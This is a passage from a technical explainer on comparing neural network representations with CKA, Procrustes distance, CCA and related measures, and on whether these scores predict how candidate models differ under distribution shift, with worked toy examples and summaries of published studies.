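The overlap between two models' lists of nearest neighbors doesn't change if a distortion leaves every list intact, so it can miss large changes in how far apart groups of inputs are. But when many inputs are about equally close, tiny changes in the activations alter which of them are on the list. The overlap also depends on k, the number of neighbors in each list. With n inputs, unrelated representations have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), and when k reaches n − 1 the overlap is always 1. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting in fine-tuned models, describes CKNNA, which combines the two approaches by calculating CKA only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbors in both models.

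The table shows which changes leave each score the same.

| Measure | Reordering or rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Adding a constant to a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Procrustes distance | Same | Same if normalized | Can change | Same if centered |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Neighbor overlap (cosine) | Same | Same | Can change | Same if centered |

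A measure that ignores more kinds of change to a representation is less able to tell models apart. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of 35 image models, CKA separated model families (models with the same kind of architecture and training) better than Procrustes, which separated them better than the CCA variants.

### Choosing the layer, the positions and the inputs

The safest approach is to compare the same layer in every candidate and repeat this at several depths. Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers were similar even in networks trained on different image datasets, while later layers were not. A pool can therefore look uniform in an early layer and varied in a late one. The layer just before the output is a common choice because the final answer depends on it directly.

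The exact place within a layer where activations are recorded also matters. Many networks consist of blocks, each of which adds its result to its input. Kornblith and colleagues found that activations recorded after these additions resembled one another across the network, while activations from inside the blocks did not. Comparing one model's activations after an addition with another's from inside a block could make similar models look different.

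Image networks often have a separate set of activations for each position in the picture. Concatenating them into one row per image makes the representation very wide. For example, a layer with 512 channels (the features it computes at each position) on a 7 × 7 grid has 25,088 activations per image. Concatenation also makes two models look different if they compute the same features one position apart. Averaging over positions leaves 512 columns and removes this sensitivity, but discards information about where things are.

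Language models raise the same problem, because they have one vector of activations for each token (a word or part of a word). The developer can get one row per text by using the last token or by averaging over all tokens. In models that read from left to right, only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. Averaging may blur a difference that occurs at a single word. The developer can also treat every token as its own row, but then long texts count for more. The rows are also not independent, so 10,000 tokens from 50 texts provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate texts. This option also requires the models to split the text in the same way. If they don't, the developer has to average the activations within each word or text first.

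Held-out and deployment inputs need separate scores here too. CCA needs more inputs than units, preferably several times as many. Ciernik and colleagues, in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), recalculated CKA on 500 random subsets of images. Linear CKA was stable for every pair of models with 10,000 images per subset. An RBF version that emphasized close pairs still varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images per subset. Scores that are stable across subsets can still be biased, because the same bias can affect every subset of a given size.

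### How CKA scores can mislead

With few inputs, the standard CKA formula gives high scores to representations that have nothing in common. For two matrices of independent random numbers with n rows and p columns each, an approximation that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote simplifies to

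CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

On 1,000 inputs, unrelated layers would score about 0.09 with 100 units, 0.50 with 1,000 and 0.91 with 10,000. On 10,000 images, unrelated layers with 25,088 activations per image, as in the earlier example, would score about 0.71. Averaging those activations down to 512 would reduce the chance score to 0.05. Real activations are correlated with one another, so their values will differ from these. The chance level for the four photographs is roughly 0.3, so the score of 0.22 is no evidence of similarity.

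The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, which contain each input's similarity to itself. These entries are always positive, so they add to the overlap even if the models have nothing in common. The debiased version sets the diagonals to zero and then centers the remaining entries:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + s/((n − 1)(n − 2))

Here rᵢ is the sum of row i and s is the sum of all entries. The rest of the calculation is the same. Scores can now range from −1 to 1, and unrelated representations score about zero. Models A and B score −0.32.

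Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. The standard score rose with the number of columns, while the debiased score stayed near zero. They also compared an image classifier with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures barely lowered the standard score, but the debiased score fell to zero. A developer can run the same check on two models by shuffling the rows of one representation. If the score stays high, the original score is little evidence of whether the models treat the same inputs alike.

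A few unusual inputs can also dominate CKA. Dot products grow with the length of the activation vectors, and CKA multiplies dot products together, so an input ten times as far from the center as the others can count thousands of times as much. For two unrelated representations of 1,000 inputs with 100 units each, standard CKA rises from 0.09 to about 0.5 if one input is ten times as far out as usual in both. Debiasing removes the effect of a single outlier, because most of that effect comes from the diagonal, but it doesn't help if several outliers lie together. Moving ten inputs as a group to three times the usual distance in both models raises the debiased score from zero to about 0.4.

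This sensitivity makes it possible to change a CKA score without changing what the model does. According to Murphy and colleagues' summary, Davari and co-authors showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023) and two earlier papers that CKA is sensitive to shifting the activations of a subset of inputs, and that deliberate manipulation can move the score almost at will while the network's behavior stays the same. For instance, shifting some activations in a direction that the next layer multiplies by zero changes the similarity matrix without changing any output.

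Training could accidentally produce a group of inputs whose representations lie far from the rest, even though nobody is likely to manipulate the scores of an ordinary candidate pool. Recalculating CKA without the 1 percent of inputs farthest from the center, and again within each class, is a useful check. If the score changes a lot, a small group of inputs was responsible for the original score.

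### Scores for individual inputs

An average over thousands of inputs can hide the few on which two models differ. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, proposed a score for each input called pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA). It uses the same centered similarity matrices as linear CKA but compares them one row at a time:

PNKA(i) = Σⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

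The score is high if input i has the same pattern of similarities to all the other inputs in both models. Like CKA, it ignores rotation and uniform scaling. It also includes each input's similarity to itself, so it has the same upward bias when there are more units than inputs.

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights and compared them on 10,000 test images of ten kinds of objects. Overall similarity was high, but about 710 images had PNKA scores below 0.85, and the two models' predictions differed on most of these. A developer could therefore sort unlabeled deployment inputs by PNKA score and inspect the lowest-scoring ones, which may include some on which the models give the same answer.

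Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, use neighbor overlap for the same purpose. They choose one model as the anchor and find each image's 50 nearest neighbors in a large reference collection, once with the anchor and once with each of the other models. The image's score is the share of the anchor's neighbors that are also among another model's neighbors, averaged over the other models.

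They then trained a small network to predict this score from only the anchor's activations for an image, without running the other models. With each of six pretrained image models as the anchor, the correlation between predicted and measured scores on new images was between 0.70 and 0.77, so the predictions explained about half to three fifths of the variance.

Some of this predictability arises because the anchor itself contributes to the score. When Ma and colleagues used the activations of one model, CLIP, to predict the overlap among three others, the correlation was 0.58. That is still well above zero, so there must be some images that different models tend to represent differently. Low overlap on such an image is partly due to the image rather than the particular pair of models.

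The predictions were less accurate on unfamiliar data. Without retraining, the correlation ranged from 0.41 on satellite images to 0.66 on aircraft, and it fell to 0.39 on images with heavy noise. A simpler predictor did worse even on familiar images, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.54. Measured disagreement only weakly predicted which images a classifier would get wrong. On nine datasets, its average rank correlation with the error of a simple classifier built on CLIP was 0.18.

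All of these models were pretrained separately and differed in architecture, training data or training method. Reruns of one pipeline differ much less, so the predictor might not work as well for them. If it did work as well for reruns, a developer could use a single candidate to decide which deployment inputs to examine first.

### Does similarity carry over to other data?

Kolling and colleagues found that two models were more likely to represent an image differently if it came from outside the training distribution. A high CKA on held-out data may therefore overstate how similar the models are on shifted inputs.

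Choosing among candidates may only require that the ranking of pairs by similarity stays the same across datasets, so that the most similar pair on one dataset is also the most similar on another. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that this consistency depends on the training objective, the task a model learns from, such as predicting labels or matching images to captions. Models from one pipeline share an objective, so the consistency associated with that objective affects the whole pool. Measures that emphasize close neighbors are also more sensitive to the choice of images, as Ciernik and colleagues found with their RBF version.

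A developer can test this without labels by scoring every pair of candidates on both held-out and deployment inputs. If the two sets of scores rank the pairs in nearly the same order, the held-out scores are a reasonable guide to which candidates are most alike in deployment. Otherwise, only the deployment scores are relevant to that question.

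## Why similar representations can give different outputs, and different representations the same outputs

A similarity score between two hidden layers depends on how their activations vary across inputs, but the later layers may use only a small part of the representation to produce the output. Two models can therefore have nearly identical representations and different outputs, or very different representations and identical outputs.

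### Nearly identical representations, different outputs

Suppose a developer tests two models on photographs of a cow or a camel, on grass or sand, by day or at night, with all eight combinations equally common. Let u, v and w be vectors with one entry per photograph. The entries of u are positive for day and negative for night, those of v are positive for cows and negative for camels, and those of w are positive for grass and negative for sand. All entries have the same absolute value, chosen so that each vector has length 1. Because the combinations are equally common, the entries of each vector average zero and any two of the vectors are perpendicular.

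The last hidden layer of one model, the "animal model", has two units with activations [10u, v]. The same layer of the "ground model" has activations [10u, w]. Each model outputs "cow" if its second activation is positive and "camel" otherwise. The table gives the activations for the daytime photographs, rescaled to whole numbers. For the night photographs, the first number is −10 and the labels are the same.

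| Photograph | Animal model | Label | Ground model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 10, 1 | cow | 10, 1 | cow |
| Cow on sand | 10, 1 | cow | 10, −1 | camel |
| Camel on grass | 10, −1 | camel | 10, 1 | cow |
| Camel on sand | 10, −1 | camel | 10, −1 | camel |

The models disagree on half of the photographs, but their linear CKA is 0.9999. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared dot products between each column of one representation and each column of the other. Only the two day-and-night columns have a nonzero dot product, so the numerator is 100² = 10,000. The same sum computed within either model is 100² + 1² = 10,001, so CKA is 10,000/10,001.

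Procrustes distance is hardly more sensitive. The squared distance between the raw representations is 2, all of it from the column that decides the label, but each representation has a squared norm of 101. Dividing each representation by its norm reduces the squared distance to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 2. Mean CCA is 0.5 because one pair of directions is perfectly correlated and the other is uncorrelated.

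In the training data, all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand, so v and w are the same vector. The two models have identical activations and outputs on every in-distribution photograph. CKA and CCA are therefore 1, Procrustes distance and the disagreement rate are 0, and no other measure taken on those photographs could distinguish the models.

### Different representations, identical outputs

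Conversely, representations can differ in ways that don't affect the output. For example, one model might have the hidden layer [u, v] and another [10u, v], with the second model's next layer multiplying the first unit by a tenth of the original weight. The larger activation and smaller weight cancel, so the models give identical outputs on every input, even though the linear CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.71.

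An unused unit can lower the score much further. Let z be another vector of the same kind, perpendicular to the others. It might record whether a picture is upright or sideways. Suppose one model has [u, v] and the other has [u, v, 10z]. If the next layer gives the third unit a weight of zero, the outputs are again identical, but CKA is 0.014.

| Hidden layers | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | Mean CCA | Disagreement |
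|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10u, v] and [10u, w] | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 50% |
| [u, v] and [10u, v] | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1 | 0% |
| [u, v] and [u, v, 10z] | 0.014 | 1.72 | 1 | 0% |

A developer who ranked these three pairs by CKA or Procrustes distance would conclude that the first pair is the least diverse, although it is the only one whose outputs differ.

Copying units has a similar effect. Suppose one model has 100 copies of u and one of v, while another has one copy of u and 100 of v. If the next layer divides its weight among the copies, both models can compute the same function, but their CKA is 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can reduce linear CKA to zero between networks that are aligned in the paper's weaker sense. It also proves that a version of CKA that first removes the effects of scaling and duplication avoids this problem.

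Random noise in directions that the output doesn't use can also make representations differ without changing the outputs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that if one of two otherwise identical representations contains strong noise spread over many dimensions, their CKA falls to roughly √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions of the noise-free representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.1.

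### How each measure weights directions

Kornblith and colleagues show where CKA's behavior comes from by rewriting it in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a representation varies most, second most and so on. Let aᵢ be the i-th component of one representation, with variance λᵢ, and bⱼ the j-th component of the other, with variance μⱼ. Treating each component as a vector of length 1 over the inputs, linear CKA is

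CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Mean squared CCA is the same sum of squared dot products without the variances, divided by the number of components in the narrower layer. CKA multiplies each squared dot product by the variances of the two components, so a direction that is ten times as strong in both models has 100 times the variance in each and 10,000 times the influence.

A stronger day-and-night unit quickly hides the difference between the animal and ground models. If its strength is s instead of 10, CKA is s⁴/(s⁴ + 1) and the squared Procrustes distance is 2/(s² + 1).

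| Strength s | Variance in the deciding unit | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | Mean CCA | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 50% |

SVCCA does even worse at a strength of 10. The day-and-night unit alone accounts for 99.01 percent of the variance, just above the usual 99 percent cutoff. SVCCA therefore discards the unit that determines the label and gives a score of 1.

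Ordinary CCA is also unreliable, even though its scores look the most sensible in these examples. If two models share 99 of 100 equally strong directions and the output depends only on the hundredth, mean CCA is 0.99, but the models can still disagree on half of the inputs. If they share only the direction that determines the output, mean CCA is 0.01, but they always agree. An output layer can give any weight to any direction, so a similarity measure with fixed weights can't predict output agreement in general. Weighting the directions by each model's own output weights would amount to comparing outputs.

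Variance carries some information about what a network uses. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had learned the same ten classes from different starting weights. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the representations matched mainly in the ten or so dimensions with the most variance. Since there were also ten classes, training may have given the most variance to directions that separate them. However, there is no reason for training to strengthen a distinction that matters only on shifted inputs.

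### How much of a layer can disappear before CKA registers it

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether this weighting matters in a real network. They deleted the principal components of the last layer of the language model BERT one by one, starting with the lowest-variance component. As they did so, they compared the reduced representation with the original and measured how well a simple linear classifier, or probe, could use what remained to tell positive from negative sentences.

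Ding and colleagues counted the deletion as detected once a measure's score exceeded the average distance between BERT models trained from different seeds. With nothing deleted, the probe was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
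| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The layer has 768 units, so CKA detected the change only when about 23 components were left. The order in which the three measures responded also fits the argument about variance, since CKA weights strong directions most heavily and responded last. Two models in a candidate pool can therefore have a CKA score typical of two reruns and still differ greatly in the information that a classifier could use.

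The test probably exaggerates the problem for classifiers evaluated on the task they were trained for. Ding and colleagues used a BERT model that had been pretrained but not trained on sentiment, so there was little reason to expect sentiment to account for much of the variance. The probe was also a new classifier, so its accuracy measures the information that remained in the layer, not what BERT itself would have output.

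Measures that are more sensitive to small directions can be worse at separating differences between layers from differences between seeds. In a second test, Ding and colleagues compared the layers of BERT models with different pretraining seeds, averaging over five pairs. Measured by PWCCA, the seventh layers of two models were farther apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. With CKA, they could distinguish the seventh layer of another model from the fourth or tenth layer of the same one. With Procrustes distance, they could do so only for layers four or five apart.

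Ding and colleagues count PWCCA's result as a failure because depth strongly affects probe accuracy and the seed affects it only weakly. They acknowledge that the seed sometimes does affect accuracy and that their initial assumption needs refinement. But in a pool of reruns, the developer wants to measure differences between seeds. A high PWCCA distance between two candidates could reflect a difference in accuracy caused by the seed, or small directions that neither model uses.

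### When a few inputs account for the disagreement

Averaging over inputs can hide a difference between models even if all directions are equally strong. Suppose the two models have [u, v] and [u, w], and only 2 percent of deployment photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, in equal numbers. The models disagree on all of those photographs and agree on the rest. The correlation between v and w is 1 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.96, and CKA is (1 + 0.96²)/2, or about 0.96.

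For comparison, Kolling and colleagues measured an average CKA of 0.925 between image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. A developer who saw 0.96 would probably conclude that the two models were more alike than two training runs of the same model, and would have no reason to suspect that they always disagree about cows in deserts.

PNKA, the version of CKA that scores each input separately, detects the difference in this example, with scores of 0.98 for the ordinary photographs and 0.02 for the disputed ones. But PNKA weights directions by variance, as CKA does. If the day-and-night unit has strength 10, the disputed photographs score 0.9998, and even a little measurement noise would hide them.

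Kolling and colleagues found that low PNKA scores were linked to differing predictions, which suggests that PNKA finds inputs that real networks classify differently. The same pattern appeared with other network designs and on a harder 100-class task.

This evidence has some limits. Kolling and colleagues counted an image as agreed only if all six models in three pairs gave it the same label, so the pair being compared may have agreed on some of the disputed images. They also plotted agreed and disputed images as separate distributions, each adding up to 100 percent, so the plots show that disputed images tend to score lower but don't directly show how likely a low-scoring image is to be disputed. Low-scoring images were also more likely to be misclassified, so a low PNKA score may partly reflect that an image is difficult for any model.

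### The same representation, used differently

If the models are compared only on the disputed photographs, the representational scores show no difference between them. On those photographs w = −v, so the hidden layers, [u, v] and [u, −v], are mirror images. CKA and CCA are therefore 1 and Procrustes distance is 0, although the models disagree on every photograph.

Similarity measures ignore mirror images because the next layer can undo them by reversing the sign of a weight. Whether it does depends on the model, and a measure computed only from the hidden layer doesn't capture this. Klabunde and colleagues give a related reason for not applying these measures to outputs. A measure that ignores column order would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if they always assigned full probability to different classes.

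Two models can also have the same representation but use different parts of it. If both have [u, v, w], but one outputs "cow" when v is positive and the other when w is positive, no comparison of their hidden layers will show a difference. Real networks may well represent both the animal and the ground, so this case is plausible.

Teney and colleagues' twelve tissue classifiers, described earlier, come close to this. All twelve received the same activations from one fixed network, but their accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals differed.

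One inference from outputs to representations does hold. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ, and differences in the final layer can't fully explain this, their representations must differ at some layer. A developer who finds such a disagreement can therefore look for the layer where it arises. A difference in representations, however, may or may not affect the outputs.

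### What fixes the representation in a linear network

These examples show that a function doesn't determine its representation, but they don't show how much the representation can vary. Braun and colleagues calculate this exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and W₁x is the hidden representation.

The weights can vary in three ways without changing the network's outputs on the training data. First, W₂ can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations, as described earlier. Second, the hidden layer can carry input features irrelevant to the task if W₂ gives them zero weight or cancels their effect. Third, W₁ can map input directions that never occur in the training data to any hidden activations.

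A network that merely fits the training data as well as possible can have almost any hidden representation. Braun and colleagues showed this on a task in which the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a solution with the minimum training error whose hidden activations, plotted as points, formed an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic because the similarities between inputs depend on the particular weights, whereas in a task-specific representation the training data alone determine those similarities.

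Solutions that minimize ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum of all squared weights, all have the same task-specific hidden representation, except for rotation. Two such networks trained on the same data would therefore have a CKA of 1 on that data. The same is true of solutions that minimize ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains the training inputs and ‖W₁X‖² measures the size of the hidden activations. But the two conditions generally lead to different representations, so a network that meets one condition can look dissimilar to a network that meets the other, even if both compute the same function.

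Robustness to noise favors a task-specific representation only if the noise is in the weights. For example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output copies its input when w₂w₁ = 1. Noise of variance σ² in the input then adds σ²(w₂w₁)² = σ² to the expected squared error, however large or small the individual weights are.

If the noise is in the weights and the input is 1, it adds about σ²(w₁² + w₂²). With both weights equal to 1, the increase is 2σ². With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the increase is about 100σ², or fifty times as much. More generally, Braun and colleagues prove that, if the noise is scaled suitably, the networks least affected by weight noise are exactly those that minimize ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². All of these have task-specific representations, whereas the networks least affected by input noise include many with task-agnostic ones.

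This suggests that comparing representations across a pool is most informative when all candidates come from a training procedure that favors small weights. Braun and colleagues suggest that such a preference could explain why separately trained systems often develop similar representations, but they describe it as a tendency of the training method, not a general principle. In simulations, they also tested how well one network's hidden layer could linearly predict another's. Prediction accuracy depended mostly on each network's type of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

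The result most relevant to distribution shift is that, in two-layer linear networks, the hidden representation on training data gives no information about performance on a different dataset. Error on that dataset depends on how the network responds to input directions that are absent from the training data, and those responses don't affect the hidden activations on the training inputs. The animal and ground models are an example, because they differ only in how they respond to combinations that never occurred in training.

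Braun and colleagues found that networks with nonlinear units can also change their representations while keeping the same predictions. In a network with 1,024 hidden units that recognized handwritten digits, they changed the activations until they formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted labels on the training set. They also rewrote trained networks by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding unused ones, none of which affects the output. The rewritten networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights, although duplication did less harm than the other two changes.

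The analysis shows which solutions exist, but not which ones ordinary training reaches. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the elephant, for example. Experiments are needed to determine how far apart the representations of equally good reruns are, and whether the differences matter.

### When similar representations do guarantee similar function

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Both this result and that of Braun and colleagues are correct, although they seem to contradict each other, because the two papers define the terms differently.

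Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. They call them functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other does. Similar representations are always functionally similar because the correct answer is a function of the input, so representations with the same information about the input must have the same information about the answer. The reverse is false because two representations can contain the same information about the answer and differ in details irrelevant to the task.

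This definition of function assumes a perfect output layer that extracts everything available, regardless of the output layers the models actually have. Braun and colleagues instead keep each network's trained output weights and examine what the whole network computes. The table applies both views to the invented models, using the task of naming the animal. Any linear map can be used here to reconstruct one representation from the other.

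| Hidden layers | Each can reconstruct the other | Equally informative about the animal | Trained models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| [10u, v] and [10u, w] | No, only 99% of the variance | No | On half of the photographs |
| [u, v, w] in both, with different output weights | Yes | Yes | On half of the photographs |
| [u, v] and [10u, v] | Yes | Yes | Always |
| [u, v] and [u, v, 10z] | In one direction only | Yes | Always |

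The first row is consistent with the theorem, which requires perfect reconstruction. A reconstruction that captures 99 percent of the variance can still miss the information that identifies the animal, so the outputs can differ. In the second row, reconstruction is perfect, but the models still disagree because their output layers use different information.

Perfect information is hard to measure, so Almudévar and Ortega also prove a version for a limited set of maps, such as linear ones. They test function by stitching, which means training a map from one model's hidden layer to another's and then running the second model's remaining layers on the result. If accuracy stays high, the first representation contains the information those layers need. They do this in both directions and keep the worse score, because a map often works in only one. For example, a map can produce [u, v] from [u,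 v, 10z] but not the reverse, because [u, v] doesn't contain z.

Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the probability that stitching preserved more than 95 percent of the accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. Stitching also often preserved accuracy when similarity was low, as the theory predicts. Among networks without convolutional layers, CKA closely tracked how well one representation could be rotated and rescaled to fit the other (R² = 0.937).

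These results are weak evidence about a pool of equally accurate candidates. Stitching scores compare accuracies, and two models with the same accuracy can be wrong on different inputs. The comparisons also covered layers at different depths, whose similarity varies widely, whereas the candidates in a pool of reruns may all score close together. Almudévar and Ortega tested only image classifiers trained on labeled data, and none were transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

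Which of the two definitions to use depends on what the developer plans to do with the models. A developer who will keep the hidden layers and train a new output layer on deployment data needs to know what information each representation contains, and can test this with stitching or a probe. If the developer will deploy the candidates unchanged, their trained output layers matter too, so the developer has to compare their outputs.

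## Which measure predicts behavior under distribution shift

A developer usually has to judge the candidates before labeled deployment data exist, so a diversity measure is most useful if its value on ordinary or unlabeled inputs predicts how the models will differ after a shift. Distances between representations predicted these differences moderately well in one much-studied pool and poorly in three other tests. Disagreement on unlabeled inputs can predict how far accuracy will fall across a varied group of models, but it helps less in choosing among models that start out equally accurate.

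### A test to repeat on one's own pool

Ding and colleagues, who ran the component-deletion test described earlier, also devised a way to check whether a distance between representations tracks behavior. It requires a pool and some labeled shifted data:

1. Measure every model's accuracy on the shifted data and take the most accurate model as the reference.
2. For each other model, calculate the accuracy gap, which is the reference's accuracy minus the model's own.
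3. Calculate the distance between that model's representation and the reference's, for example the Procrustes distance or 1 − CKA. The inputs for this step can be ordinary ones.
4. Rank the models by gap and by distance, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the reference gets 55 percent of the shifted inputs right and four other models get 50, 40, 30 and 10 percent. Their distances from the reference are 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.20. Only the two middle models are out of order, so the rank correlation between accuracy gap and distance is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15), or 0.8. The reference's own gap and distance are both zero, so counting it as a fifth model would raise the correlation to 0.9 without adding any information. It is best to leave the reference out of the correlation when the pool is small.

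A weak model would make a poor reference because other weak models may make different mistakes. Their representations could then be far from the reference's despite similar accuracy.

Small pools provide little evidence about which measure predicts best. Ten models give only nine distances, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.55 requires roughly 25 models.

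### Results on four shifted tests

Ding and colleagues applied the test to three pools of 100 models each. The first was the pool of BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI with different seeds and tested on HANS. The second contained smaller BERT models, also fine-tuned on MNLI, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. Ding and colleagues tested these on sentence pairs involving antonyms and on pairs involving numbers. The third contained small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. These classifiers averaged 90.2 percent accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Ding and colleagues tested them on images with 19 kinds of corruption.

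The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over the models' layers and, for the images, over the corruptions. PWCCA is the weighted form of CCA. The table has no PWCCA value for the images because the layers had more units than there were inputs.

| Shifted test | What varied | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong label | Fine-tuning seed | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 66–71% |
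| Antonyms | Both seeds | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 58–59% |
| Numbers | Both seeds | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 51–54% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Training seed | 0.06 | 0.06 | – | 52% |

The image figures come from the paper's appendix because the paper's summary table prints two columns in the wrong order. The last column of the table above converts Kendall's τ, a second statistic from the paper, into a percentage using (1 + τ)/2. This percentage is the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one farther from the reference also has the larger accuracy gap. Guessing would give 50 percent.

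The HANS result is the best evidence for representational measures. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary MNLI sentences, where the 100 models perform almost identically, yet the distances partly predicted which models would fail when word overlap was misleading. The correlation was 0.55, so distance accounts for only about 30 percent of the variance in the models' ranks.

The other three tests are much less encouraging. With 100 models, unrelated rankings typically produce correlations of up to 0.1 in either direction, and most of the results on numbers were small enough to be due to chance. Among the image corruptions, the average Procrustes correlation ranged from 0.17 for one type of noise to −0.23 for altered contrast. A negative value means that models farther from the reference tended to be closer to it in accuracy, but one value that extreme among 19 corruptions could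 easily occur by chance.

Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failures. Accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent, so there was more variation to predict than in the other tests. It may also be harder to account for both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The first explanation fits their other results. When they compared different layers of BERT, or layers with components deleted, the measures' correlations with a probe's accuracy were between 0.75 and 0.91. The measures therefore respond to large differences in what a representation contains, but candidates from one pipeline seldom differ that much.

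### The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of measure

The averages hide large differences between layers. The next table gives the HANS correlations for five of BERT's twelve layers, including those for ordinary CCA, which Ding and colleagues report only in the appendix.

| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
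| 7 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

At layer 7, all four measures did about equally well. At the last layer, CKA had almost no predictive value, while mean CCA remained at 0.61. Linear CKA on the last layer, a common default, was the worst combination in the table.

Ding and colleagues resampled the 100 models 2,000 times to check whether the differences between measures were real. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA was reliably better than Procrustes distance, which was reliably better than CKA. In the earlier layers, the differences were not always distinguishable from chance.

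CKA's emphasis on strong directions may explain its decline. Fine-tuning probably strengthens the directions that separate the three MNLI labels, and all 100 models separate those labels about equally well on ordinary data. If so, CKA would mostly compare what the models share. The CCA measures give more weight to weak directions, some of which apparently reflected how a model in this pool would treat misleading word overlap. Ding and colleagues had first counted PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed against it, but they conclude from this evidence that some of that sensitivity reflects real differences in function.

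Middle layers also did better than the last one on antonyms. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.35 at layer 6 of 8, compared with 0.00 to 0.12 at layer 8. There was no consistent pattern on numbers. Trying every layer and reporting the best would exaggerate how well a measure predicts behavior, so the developer should choose the layer on one labeled test and check it on another.

### What the test leaves out

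The test needs labels for the shifted data, both to find the reference and to calculate the gaps. A developer who has these labels can rank the candidates by accuracy directly. Even a small labeled sample from the deployment setting works well for that, as Teney and colleagues found with tissue images. The test is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether to trust a distance measure on later, unlabeled shifts, and this requires its result to hold from one shift to another. In the pool of smaller BERT models, the Procrustes correlation was 0.24 on antonyms and 0.07 on numbers, so success on one test would have been a poor guide to the next.

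The test also reduces each model's behavior to a single accuracy figure. Suppose the reference model gets 60 percent of the items right in a two-label task and two other models each get 50 percent, so both have an accuracy gap of 10 points. One might disagree with the reference on 10 percent of the items, the minimum possible with that gap, and the other on 90 percent. A measure that placed the second model much farther from the reference would describe its behavior correctly but would do no better on the test.

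Finally, the test uses only distances from the reference, which cover 99 of the 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100 models. A developer who wants to combine models in a vote also needs the distances for the other pairs.

### Accuracy gaps and individual outputs

*ReSi* (2025), a larger benchmark, shows how much the choice of target matters. It evaluates 24 representational measures on image models, language models and graph networks, which process data structured as linked nodes. Two of its six tests compare the measures against model outputs. For each dataset, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in seed and compared every pair. One test checks whether the distance between two models' last hidden layers predicts the gap in their accuracy. The other checks whether that distance predicts the difference in their individual outputs, measured by both the disagreement rate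 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their probabilities.

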